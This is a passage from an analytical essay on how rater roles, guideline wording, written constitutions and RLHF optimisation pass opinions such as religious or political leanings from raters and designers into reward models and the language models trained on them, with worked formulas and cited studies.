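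The people who wrote the guidelines also decided how to handle disagreement. Each sample had three to five raters, who used a scale from "much better" to "much worse". Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the sample if even these were far apart, partly because they took this as a sign that the task was too subjective. If three of five raters strongly prefer a religious reply and two strongly prefer a secular one, the rule discards the two minority ratings, and support for the religious reply appears unanimous in the data. A sample with only three raters is dropped if they split two to one with strong preferences. If 60% of people strongly prefer one reply and 40% the other, only 28% of three-rater samples are kept, and the majority's reply wins in 77% of those.

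### What the raters are for

These procedures make different assumptions about which of Coyne's three roles the raters have. In practice there are four cases, because raters in the evidence role can provide evidence about either a fact or the public's views. The table gives Coyne's recommendations for each case.

| What raters do | Who should rate | A suitable question | How to combine their choices |
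|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who choose as the designers would | Which answer fits company policy? | One verdict per pair |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Usually one verdict per pair |
| Give evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Keep the percentages |
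| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

Checking raters against the designers' labels makes sense only in the first case. Agreement among raters is a sign of quality in the first two cases, but in the last two it may just mean the sample left some people out.

Coyne places InstructGPT in the first row and Anthropic's 2022 work among the procedures that seek evidence, but neither fits perfectly. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, which matters little if raters are only there to copy the researchers. Anthropic's discussions with raters on Slack mixed the researchers' views into what was supposed to be independent evidence. Vague instructions make this mixing worse. A rater who must decide whether an answer is "harmless" may apply the company's standard,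 the public's or a personal one, and the reward model then learns from a blend of all three.

Community Alignment's raters had clearer guidance. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reproduces their instructions, which told them to rely only on their own opinions and to rank answers by their own preferences, values and interests. A person who followed both sets of instructions correctly might therefore choose a religious reply for Community Alignment and a neutral one for InstructGPT.

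A skew towards the designers' views is a fault if raters are supposed to supply evidence about public opinion, but not if they merely extend the designers' judgment. It is harder to tell whether the skew is a fault if raters have the authority to decide which replies are better. Suppose a reward model scores secular replies above religious ones in a country where most people prefer the religious ones. A representative panel could legitimately have settled on secular replies after considering the matter, so we would need to know who chose the raters and whether the company overruled them. A company that correctly guessed the public's preferences without asking anyone would pass the test for evidence but not the one for authority.

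Coyne wants developers to give raters the role that suits each kind of question. For a chatbot's tone, raters can extend the designers' judgment, because companies have a legitimate interest in how their products sound. For the correct dose of a drug, raters should supply factual evidence. On political controversies, Coyne favours giving raters authority, because a handful of designers has no special right to decide them for everyone.

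One objection is that raters can't have independent authority over a company that hires them and writes their instructions. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies to supervise them, so a company could set up a panel and bind itself to the panel's decisions. That answers the objection in principle, but few raters have such a guarantee. Coyne also touches on a problem with majority rule. It is easier to accept when people who lose one vote can hope to win another, but the same religious minority could lose on every question about religion.

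### How much room principles leave

Instructions never settle every case. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare raters with judges, who need discretion when laws conflict or don't cover a case. If a user has a headache, "Take an aspirin" may better fit a principle of being helpful, while "See a doctor" better fits a principle of referring people to experts. A rater given both principles must decide which matters more. For other pairs of replies, no principle favours either one, so the instructions can't explain the rater's choice.

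Buyl and colleagues measured this discretion by applying 21 principles from a project on public input to two collections of human ratings, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. For each principle separately, GPT-4o judged which of two answers fitted it better. At least two principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs.

When all the applicable principles favoured the same answer, the HH-RLHF raters still chose the other one 28.9% of the time. In PKU-SafeRLHF the figure was between 14% and 20%, depending on what the raters had to judge. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong. Anthropic's raters had never seen the principles, and GPT-4o decided what each one implied. Since Anthropic's own researchers disagreed with the raters about 37% of the time, it is no surprise that the raters disagreed with GPT-4o in 28.9% of these cases. Two reward models that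 the researchers trained on HH-RLHF went against the principles less often, in 22% to 23% of cases. One would expect this if some of the raters' choices were random errors that partly cancelled out in training.

The conflicts reveal more about whose opinions the data contain. Buyl and colleagues gave each principle $c$ a weight $w_c$, chosen so that the probability of a rater siding with $c$ over a conflicting principle $c'$ is

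$$P(c \text{ wins over } c') = \sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, but it compares principles instead of answers. If "avoid racism and sexism" had a weight 0.85 higher than "protect free speech", raters would favor the first in about 70% of conflicts between the two.

The HH-RLHF raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave the least to helpfulness, obedience and free speech. Helpfulness naturally ranks low in data about harm, but ranking free speech low is closer to a political opinion. That ranking may have come from the question Anthropic asked, which was to pick the more harmful answer. Raters who thought offensive speech was harmful but deserved protection could only record that it was harmful.

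The reward models learned much of this ordering, even though nobody had written it down. Buyl and colleagues compared orderings by counting the share of pairs of principles that two orderings ranked in opposite ways, which would be about half if the orderings were unrelated. The two reward models trained on HH-RLHF differed from the raters on 14% and 21% of pairs.

### From the raters to the authors of a constitution

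A written constitution moves some of this influence away from raters. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had a language model judge harm by applying the company's principles. Under the earlier procedure, raters chose between answers according to their own ideas of harm. The new principles were more specific, and Coyne argues that they therefore contained more of their authors' preferences.

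The number of principles on a subject can matter as well as their content. In a passage that Buyl and colleagues quote, Anthropic explains that the language model considers one principle at a time, drawn from the list, and not the whole list at once. Suppose $k_A$ principles favour answer A, $k_B$ favour answer B, and each is equally likely to come up. If the language model applies them correctly, a reward model trained on many such comparisons will learn a score gap of

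$$r_A - r_B = \log \frac{k_A}{k_B}$$

With one principle about offensive speech and one about free expression, the gap is zero. If the writers add two more principles about offensive speech, perhaps only to cover different kinds of insult, the gap becomes $\log 3$, or about 1.1, and the less offensive answer wins 75% of the time. They would have weighted offensiveness three times as heavily as free expression, possibly without meaning to.

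OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public document, first released in 2024, that sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training and evaluation. The Spec's writers therefore influence both, and a model that has learned their view of neutrality in training will do well on a test that uses the same definition.

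Publishing the instructions makes it easier to trace a skew. If they call for neutrality on abortion and the reward model clearly favours one side, the skew probably didn't come from the authors' stated intentions. Outsiders can't make that comparison when the instructions are confidential.

### Letting the public write or amend the rules

If the people who write a constitution have so much influence, one response is to choose different people. In Collective Constitutional AI, which Coyne discusses, a group of outsiders chosen to be representative, or legitimate for some other reason, supplies the principles, and a language model applies them. The 21 principles that Buyl and colleagues used were this project's seed statements, the initial proposals in the consultation, so they aren't necessarily what the public ended up supporting.

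Buyl and colleagues' results show that even these publicly written principles often conflict, so somebody still has to decide which takes priority. For example, separate public votes for "protect free speech" and "avoid racism and sexism" don't settle what to do with an offensive joke.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with its existing Model Spec. The participants largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, puts the agreement at 80% and says the participants came from more than 50 countries.

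The 80% agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how contested the questions were. If nine in ten questions were uncontroversial and people agreed with the Spec on 85% of those, they would have agreed with it on only 35% of the rest. The sample of just over 1,000 people from more than 50 countries also averages about 20 per country, too few to say much about opinion in any one of them.

In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence but did not exercise authority, because OpenAI decided which of their objections to accept. That is a reasonable way to improve a document. Coyne's warning applies only if a company presents such a survey as the public's decision, because the company would then be shifting responsibility for choices it still controls.

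A related project on OpenAI's alignment blog lets people say more about their reasons. Participants ranked several answers to a prompt, then rated six criteria that an answer might meet, from −10 (something to avoid) to 10 (something to do). They could also write their own criteria. An ordinary comparison shows only that someone preferred a secular reply, whereas these ratings could show whether they liked its secularism or its brevity. But nobody else rated the criteria that participants wrote, so one can't tell whether any of those criteria has wide support.

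### What happens when only the instructions change

There is little direct evidence on how much instructions matter. A clean experiment would give the same answers to similar raters and vary only the instructions. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions affect raters, and in 2026 Coyne still listed this as an open question. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) cites research by Parmar and colleagues on "instruction bias", in which a dataset creator's instructions influence the people who produce the data. That research supports the idea that instructions matter but doesn't show an effect on political or religious opinions.

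The HelpSteer3 data contain indirect evidence. Raters of programming answers had extra instructions to check whether the code had enough comments. They mentioned length or detail in 38% of their explanations, compared with 31% for general prompts, and Wang and colleagues think the instructions probably explain the difference. The programming answers were also about a fifth longer, which might have prompted the same remarks.

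Another comparison in the same dataset suggests that written instructions don't fully explain how raters judge answers. Raters from two companies worked from largely the same guidelines, but one company's raters usually judged an answer clearly better or worse, while the other's more often saw a slight difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to give firmer verdicts, though those raters also had different and possibly harder prompts.

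PKU-SafeRLHF comes closest to the right experiment, because it has separate labels for which answer is better overall, which is more helpful and which is safer. Using the measure described above, Buyl and colleagues found that the "safer" labels reversed the order of 32% of pairs of principles compared with the overall labels, and the "more helpful" labels reversed 26%. Two reward models trained on the overall labels differed from those labels on only 16%. Changing the question altered the priorities more than replacing the human raters with a reward model trained on their choices. But "safer" and "better" are meant to be different questions, so this shows only that the choice of criterion matters, which few people would doubt, and not what happens when two companies define "better" in slightly different ways.

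Such experiments are easier with language models as raters. *AIR* (2025) compares six prompts for an AI rater, from one with no guidelines to one with detailed questions written for each request. The questions concern the quality of an answer, not its stance. The prompts also differ in whether the rater sees one answer or two and whether it has to explain its judgment.

Researchers could first randomly assign 800 people to two sets of instructions for choosing between a religious and a secular reply. Half would choose according to their own views, and half according to what a customer assistant should say. With one choice per person, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the study would usually detect a true effect of ten points. To test whether instructions also affect a reward model's scores, researchers could have one language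 model label the same 100,000 pairs of replies under two constitutions, then train a reward model on each set of labels. At less than a cent per comparison, the labels would cost under $2,000.

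## Whether a reward model's opinions reach the language model trained on it

Pretraining, raters and instructions influence a reward model's scores, but users see only what the policy writes. A policy can stay neutral even if its reward model favours secular answers. It can also give almost only secular answers when the reward model favours them only slightly.

### From scores to probabilities

If reinforcement learning reached the best possible trade-off between high scores and the penalty for leaving the starting model, the policy would be

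$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers, the formula is easier to read as odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \, e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

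Suppose "Love" scores 0.85 above "Freedom", the gap that corresponds to a 70/30 split among raters, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. With a penalty weight of 1, the policy answers "Love" 70% of the time, matching the raters. With a weight of 0.1, the exponent is 8.5, so the odds are about 4,900 to 1 and the policy answers "Love" more than 99.9% of the time. The table shows the share of "Love" for other starting points.

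| Penalty weight | Starts at 50% | Starts at 10% | Starts at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 70% | 21% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 33% |

The policy matches the raters in only one of these nine cases. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this mismatch would happen even if the reward model represented human preferences perfectly. With no penalty, a 51/49 split among raters would produce a policy that always gives the majority's answer. They call the extreme form of this "preference collapse", which could help explain why text-davinci-003 put over 99% of its probability on one survey option.

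Their experiments are weaker evidence of collapse than the formula. They had Llama 2 7B write pairs of answers and found that it usually assigned one answer a far higher probability than the other, perhaps because the answers differed in length and longer ones tend to be much less probable. But a model can write religious and secular answers equally often even if any particular religious answer is much less probable than any particular secular one.

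To fix this, Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the best policy reproduces the reward model's predicted shares. Models trained with the first version sometimes wrote nonsense, so they kept the ordinary penalty for text that was very improbable under the starting model. The revised method scored 1.57 for Llama 2 7B on their measure of the mismatch between policy and reward model, compared with 2.23 for standard training.

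### Whether only the ranking matters

Under the formula above, the outcome of training depends on the size of the reward gap between the answers as well as their ranking, contrary to Elle's claim. If a second reward model also prefers "Love", but by only 0.085, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 gives a policy that says "Love" 70% of the time instead of almost always.

Developers often put reward scores on a common scale before training, which would remove this difference, but the relative sizes of the gaps between scores still matter. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three answers rank them in the same order as scores of 2, 1.9 and 0. If the language model starts out equally likely to give each answer, then with a weight of 1, the first set of scores leads to shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the second to 49%, 44% and 7%.

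In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated ArmoRM's scores as people's true preferences. They then made a reward model that ranked all answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. Even after rescaling, a Pythia model trained on it improved more slowly, as measured by ArmoRM's scores, than models trained on less accurate reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly.

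What slows training down is low reward variance, which is half the average squared gap between two answers drawn from the policy:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2} \, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance, averaged over the training prompts. An eightfold drop in the average variance therefore doubles this lower bound.

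The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers are religious and score $g$ lower than the rest, this difference contributes $p(1-p)g^2$ to the variance. That is $0.25g^2$ when half the answers are religious, but only about $0.04g^2$ when 4% are. A reward model can therefore score religious answers much lower than others and still have little effect on a policy that rarely produces them. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four published reward models, the most effective reward model varied by language model.

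Elle's claim does hold for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes several answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so a tiny preference has the same effect as a large one. If secular answers always score higher and the policy writes religious ones half the time, the best of 16 answers will be religious only if all 16 are, which happens about once in 65,000 attempts.

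### The Starling experiment

Ryan and colleagues published an early comparison of a reward model's opinions with those of the language model trained on it. They tested the Starling reward model and Starling LM, both with 7 billion parameters, on opinion questions about countries, such as which has the best flag.

The researchers searched the Reddit forum AskReddit for questions about countries and kept 554 of the 957 they found, dropping duplicates, purely factual questions and questions that a country's name couldn't answer. Two of them labelled each question as asking for something good or bad, and disagreed on ten. ChatGPT wrote a template answer to each question, such as one saying that a given country has the best flag, and the researchers filled in the names of 181 countries. They ranked the countries on each question by the reward model's scores, reversed the rankings for negative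 questions, and then averaged each country's ranks.

The reward model's ranking of countries had a rank correlation of 0.926 with a 2017 Gallup poll and 0.849 with a 2023 one. The polls asked roughly 1,000 American adults how favourably they viewed 21 countries. Among the countries in both polls, the reward model ranked the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan highest and North Korea lowest. A preference for familiar names probably doesn't explain all of this, because reversing the negative questions would partly cancel it out. The ranking of all 181 countries also doesn't seem to closely follow how often Americans hear about them, since the top four were Morocco, the United States, Slovenia and New Zealand, in that order.

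Starling LM's ranking of countries correlated poorly with the reward model's and closely with those of other models built on Mistral, including the base model. Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries using perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. They concluded that if questions about countries don't come up during preference training, the rewards don't steer the language model on them, and it keeps its base model's preferences.

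This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by adding such questions to the training prompts. Measuring perplexity could also have hidden an effect. Suppose the starting model gives "France has the best flag" 100 times the probability of the same sentence about Slovenia, and training makes the Slovenian sentence five times more probable relative to the French one. The French sentence would still be 20 times as probable, so their order wouldn't change. A more sensitive test would measure how much training OpenChat 3.5 into Starling LM changed each sentence's probability (the implicit reward used in DPO), then correlate those changes with the reward scores.

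The experiment also covers only one reward model and one policy, both several years old. Opinions about countries differ from opinions on abortion or taxes, which are more likely to come up in ordinary chatbot conversations.

### When bias does get through

More recent experiments show that a reward model's leanings can spread to subjects the training prompts didn't cover. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum of 89 separately graded behaviours, drawn from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Two of these are arguing for liberal positions and arguing for conservative ones. The researchers raised the weight on one of these two and lowered the weight on the other by the same amount, then fine-tuned three language models on the highest-scoring of several candidate answers to each training prompt.

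The models' answers moved in the intended direction, including on political topics left out of training. For two of the three models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B, the range from most liberal to most conservative was at least as wide as the range among the existing models tested. Rewarding helpfulness more also made some models' answers more liberal, so a reward change that isn't openly political can still have political effects.

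Their second experiment also used ordinary neural reward models. Each prompt described a person, and the language model recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and one mostly by men. The researchers corrupted the preference data by reversing a growing share of the choices that went against gender stereotypes. The neural reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the language models trained on them, which made more stereotyped recommendations about films as well as jobs. The reward model built from graded behaviours passed on much less of it. That model could penalise treating men and women differently but had no direct way to favour the stereotype.

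The result for films suggests that the explanation for Starling is incomplete, since a policy can evidently pick up a bias on a subject its training prompts never mentioned. But the experiment by Gaebler and colleagues differed from the Starling one in ways that favour transfer. They deliberately introduced a strong, consistent bias, and film recommendations resemble job recommendations more than a question about flags resembles a typical chatbot prompt. They also fine-tuned on selected answers instead of using reinforcement learning with a penalty, and they acknowledge that the results might differ under reinforcement learning.

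A small bias among raters can grow at this stage too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes comparing two reward models, one trained on data with a given bias and one on data without it. Suppose the public prefers a religious answer by 52% to 48%, but the raters prefer the secular one by the same margin. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer, the penalty weight is 0.1, and everything else is equal, then by the formula the policy would give the secular answer 69% of the time under the raters' preferences and 31% under the public's. A four-point bias in the data would become a 38-point difference in the policy. According to the proposal, nobody has yet measured the size of this effect in real systems.

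Real systems may absorb less of a reward model's opinions, because developers stop training long before the policy reaches the optimum. In the experiments of Bhatia and colleagues, reinforcement learning barely moved the stances models had acquired in instruction tuning, though a smaller penalty let them move further. A team at Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that instruction tuning alone made Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash behave much like the released versions on safety tests. The tests covered refusals, harmful answers, moral dilemmas and cheating on programming tasks, but not political or religious opinions, and the team cautions against extending the finding to other companies' models.

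Even if reinforcement learning has little effect, reward models can influence a language model through its instruction data. Training on WildChat, a dataset of conversations with ChatGPT, made Bhatia and colleagues' models more neutral on immigration. Reward models had helped train ChatGPT, so some of their preferences may have reached these models through ChatGPT's answers.

### What an audit of a reward model can predict

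An audit of a reward model can predict much about the resulting policy if it tests the same kind of thing the policy will be judged on. Zhang and colleagues trained copies of one language model on 17 different reward models. Accuracy on CARB, their cultural benchmark, accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the policies' scores on separate cultural tests, while accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark accounted for less than 10%, so CARB was measuring more than the general quality of the reward models. Ma and colleagues likewise found that their personalisation benchmark tracked the quality of the resulting policies better than other benchmarks did.

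Both studies measured answer quality, and nobody has run the equivalent test for opinions across many reward models. Christian and colleagues suggest that the words their reward models scored highest, such as "Love" and "Freedom", will be reflected most in a trained policy, but they didn't train any policies to check. Under the formula, a high-scoring word may remain rare if the starting model almost never uses it.

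An audit that compares two opposing answers can also miss a third one. Suppose a balanced answer scores 3, a secular one 2 and a religious one 1. The audit would correctly show a secular lean, with the secular answer predicted to be preferred over the religious one 73% of the time. But if the policy started out equally likely to give each answer and was trained with a penalty weight of 0.1, it would give the balanced answer more than 99.9% of the time, so its users would see no lean.

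The side with the higher average score can even be the one the trained policy favors less. Suppose all the left-leaning answers to a question score 1, while half the right-leaning ones score 0 and the other half 1.5. The left-leaning answers average 1 and the right-leaning ones 0.75. If the starting model leans left and right equally often, and writes the two kinds of right-leaning answer equally often, a penalty weight of 0.1 produces a policy that leans right about 99% of the time, because training concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring answers. The average gap that Fulay and colleagues measured between left-leaning and right-leaning statements is therefore an uncertain guide to what a policy trained on those reward models would write.

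An auditor could make a better prediction by having the starting model write many answers to each contested question, scoring them all, and applying the formula with the developer's penalty weight. This would account for the starting model's habits and for balanced answers, and would take little more work than an ordinary audit. However, it would predict only the endpoint of ideal training. The auditor would also need to know which prompts, other rewards, and later training stages the developer used, and how long training ran. Outsiders rarely have this information for a commercial chatbot.

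An audit of the released model avoids these problems because it examines what users get, but it can't show which stage of training produced a lean. A developer could find out by training two policies from the same starting model, on the same prompts, with reward models that differ only in how they score religious and secular answers. Any difference between the policies beyond what repeated runs produce by chance would come from the reward models.
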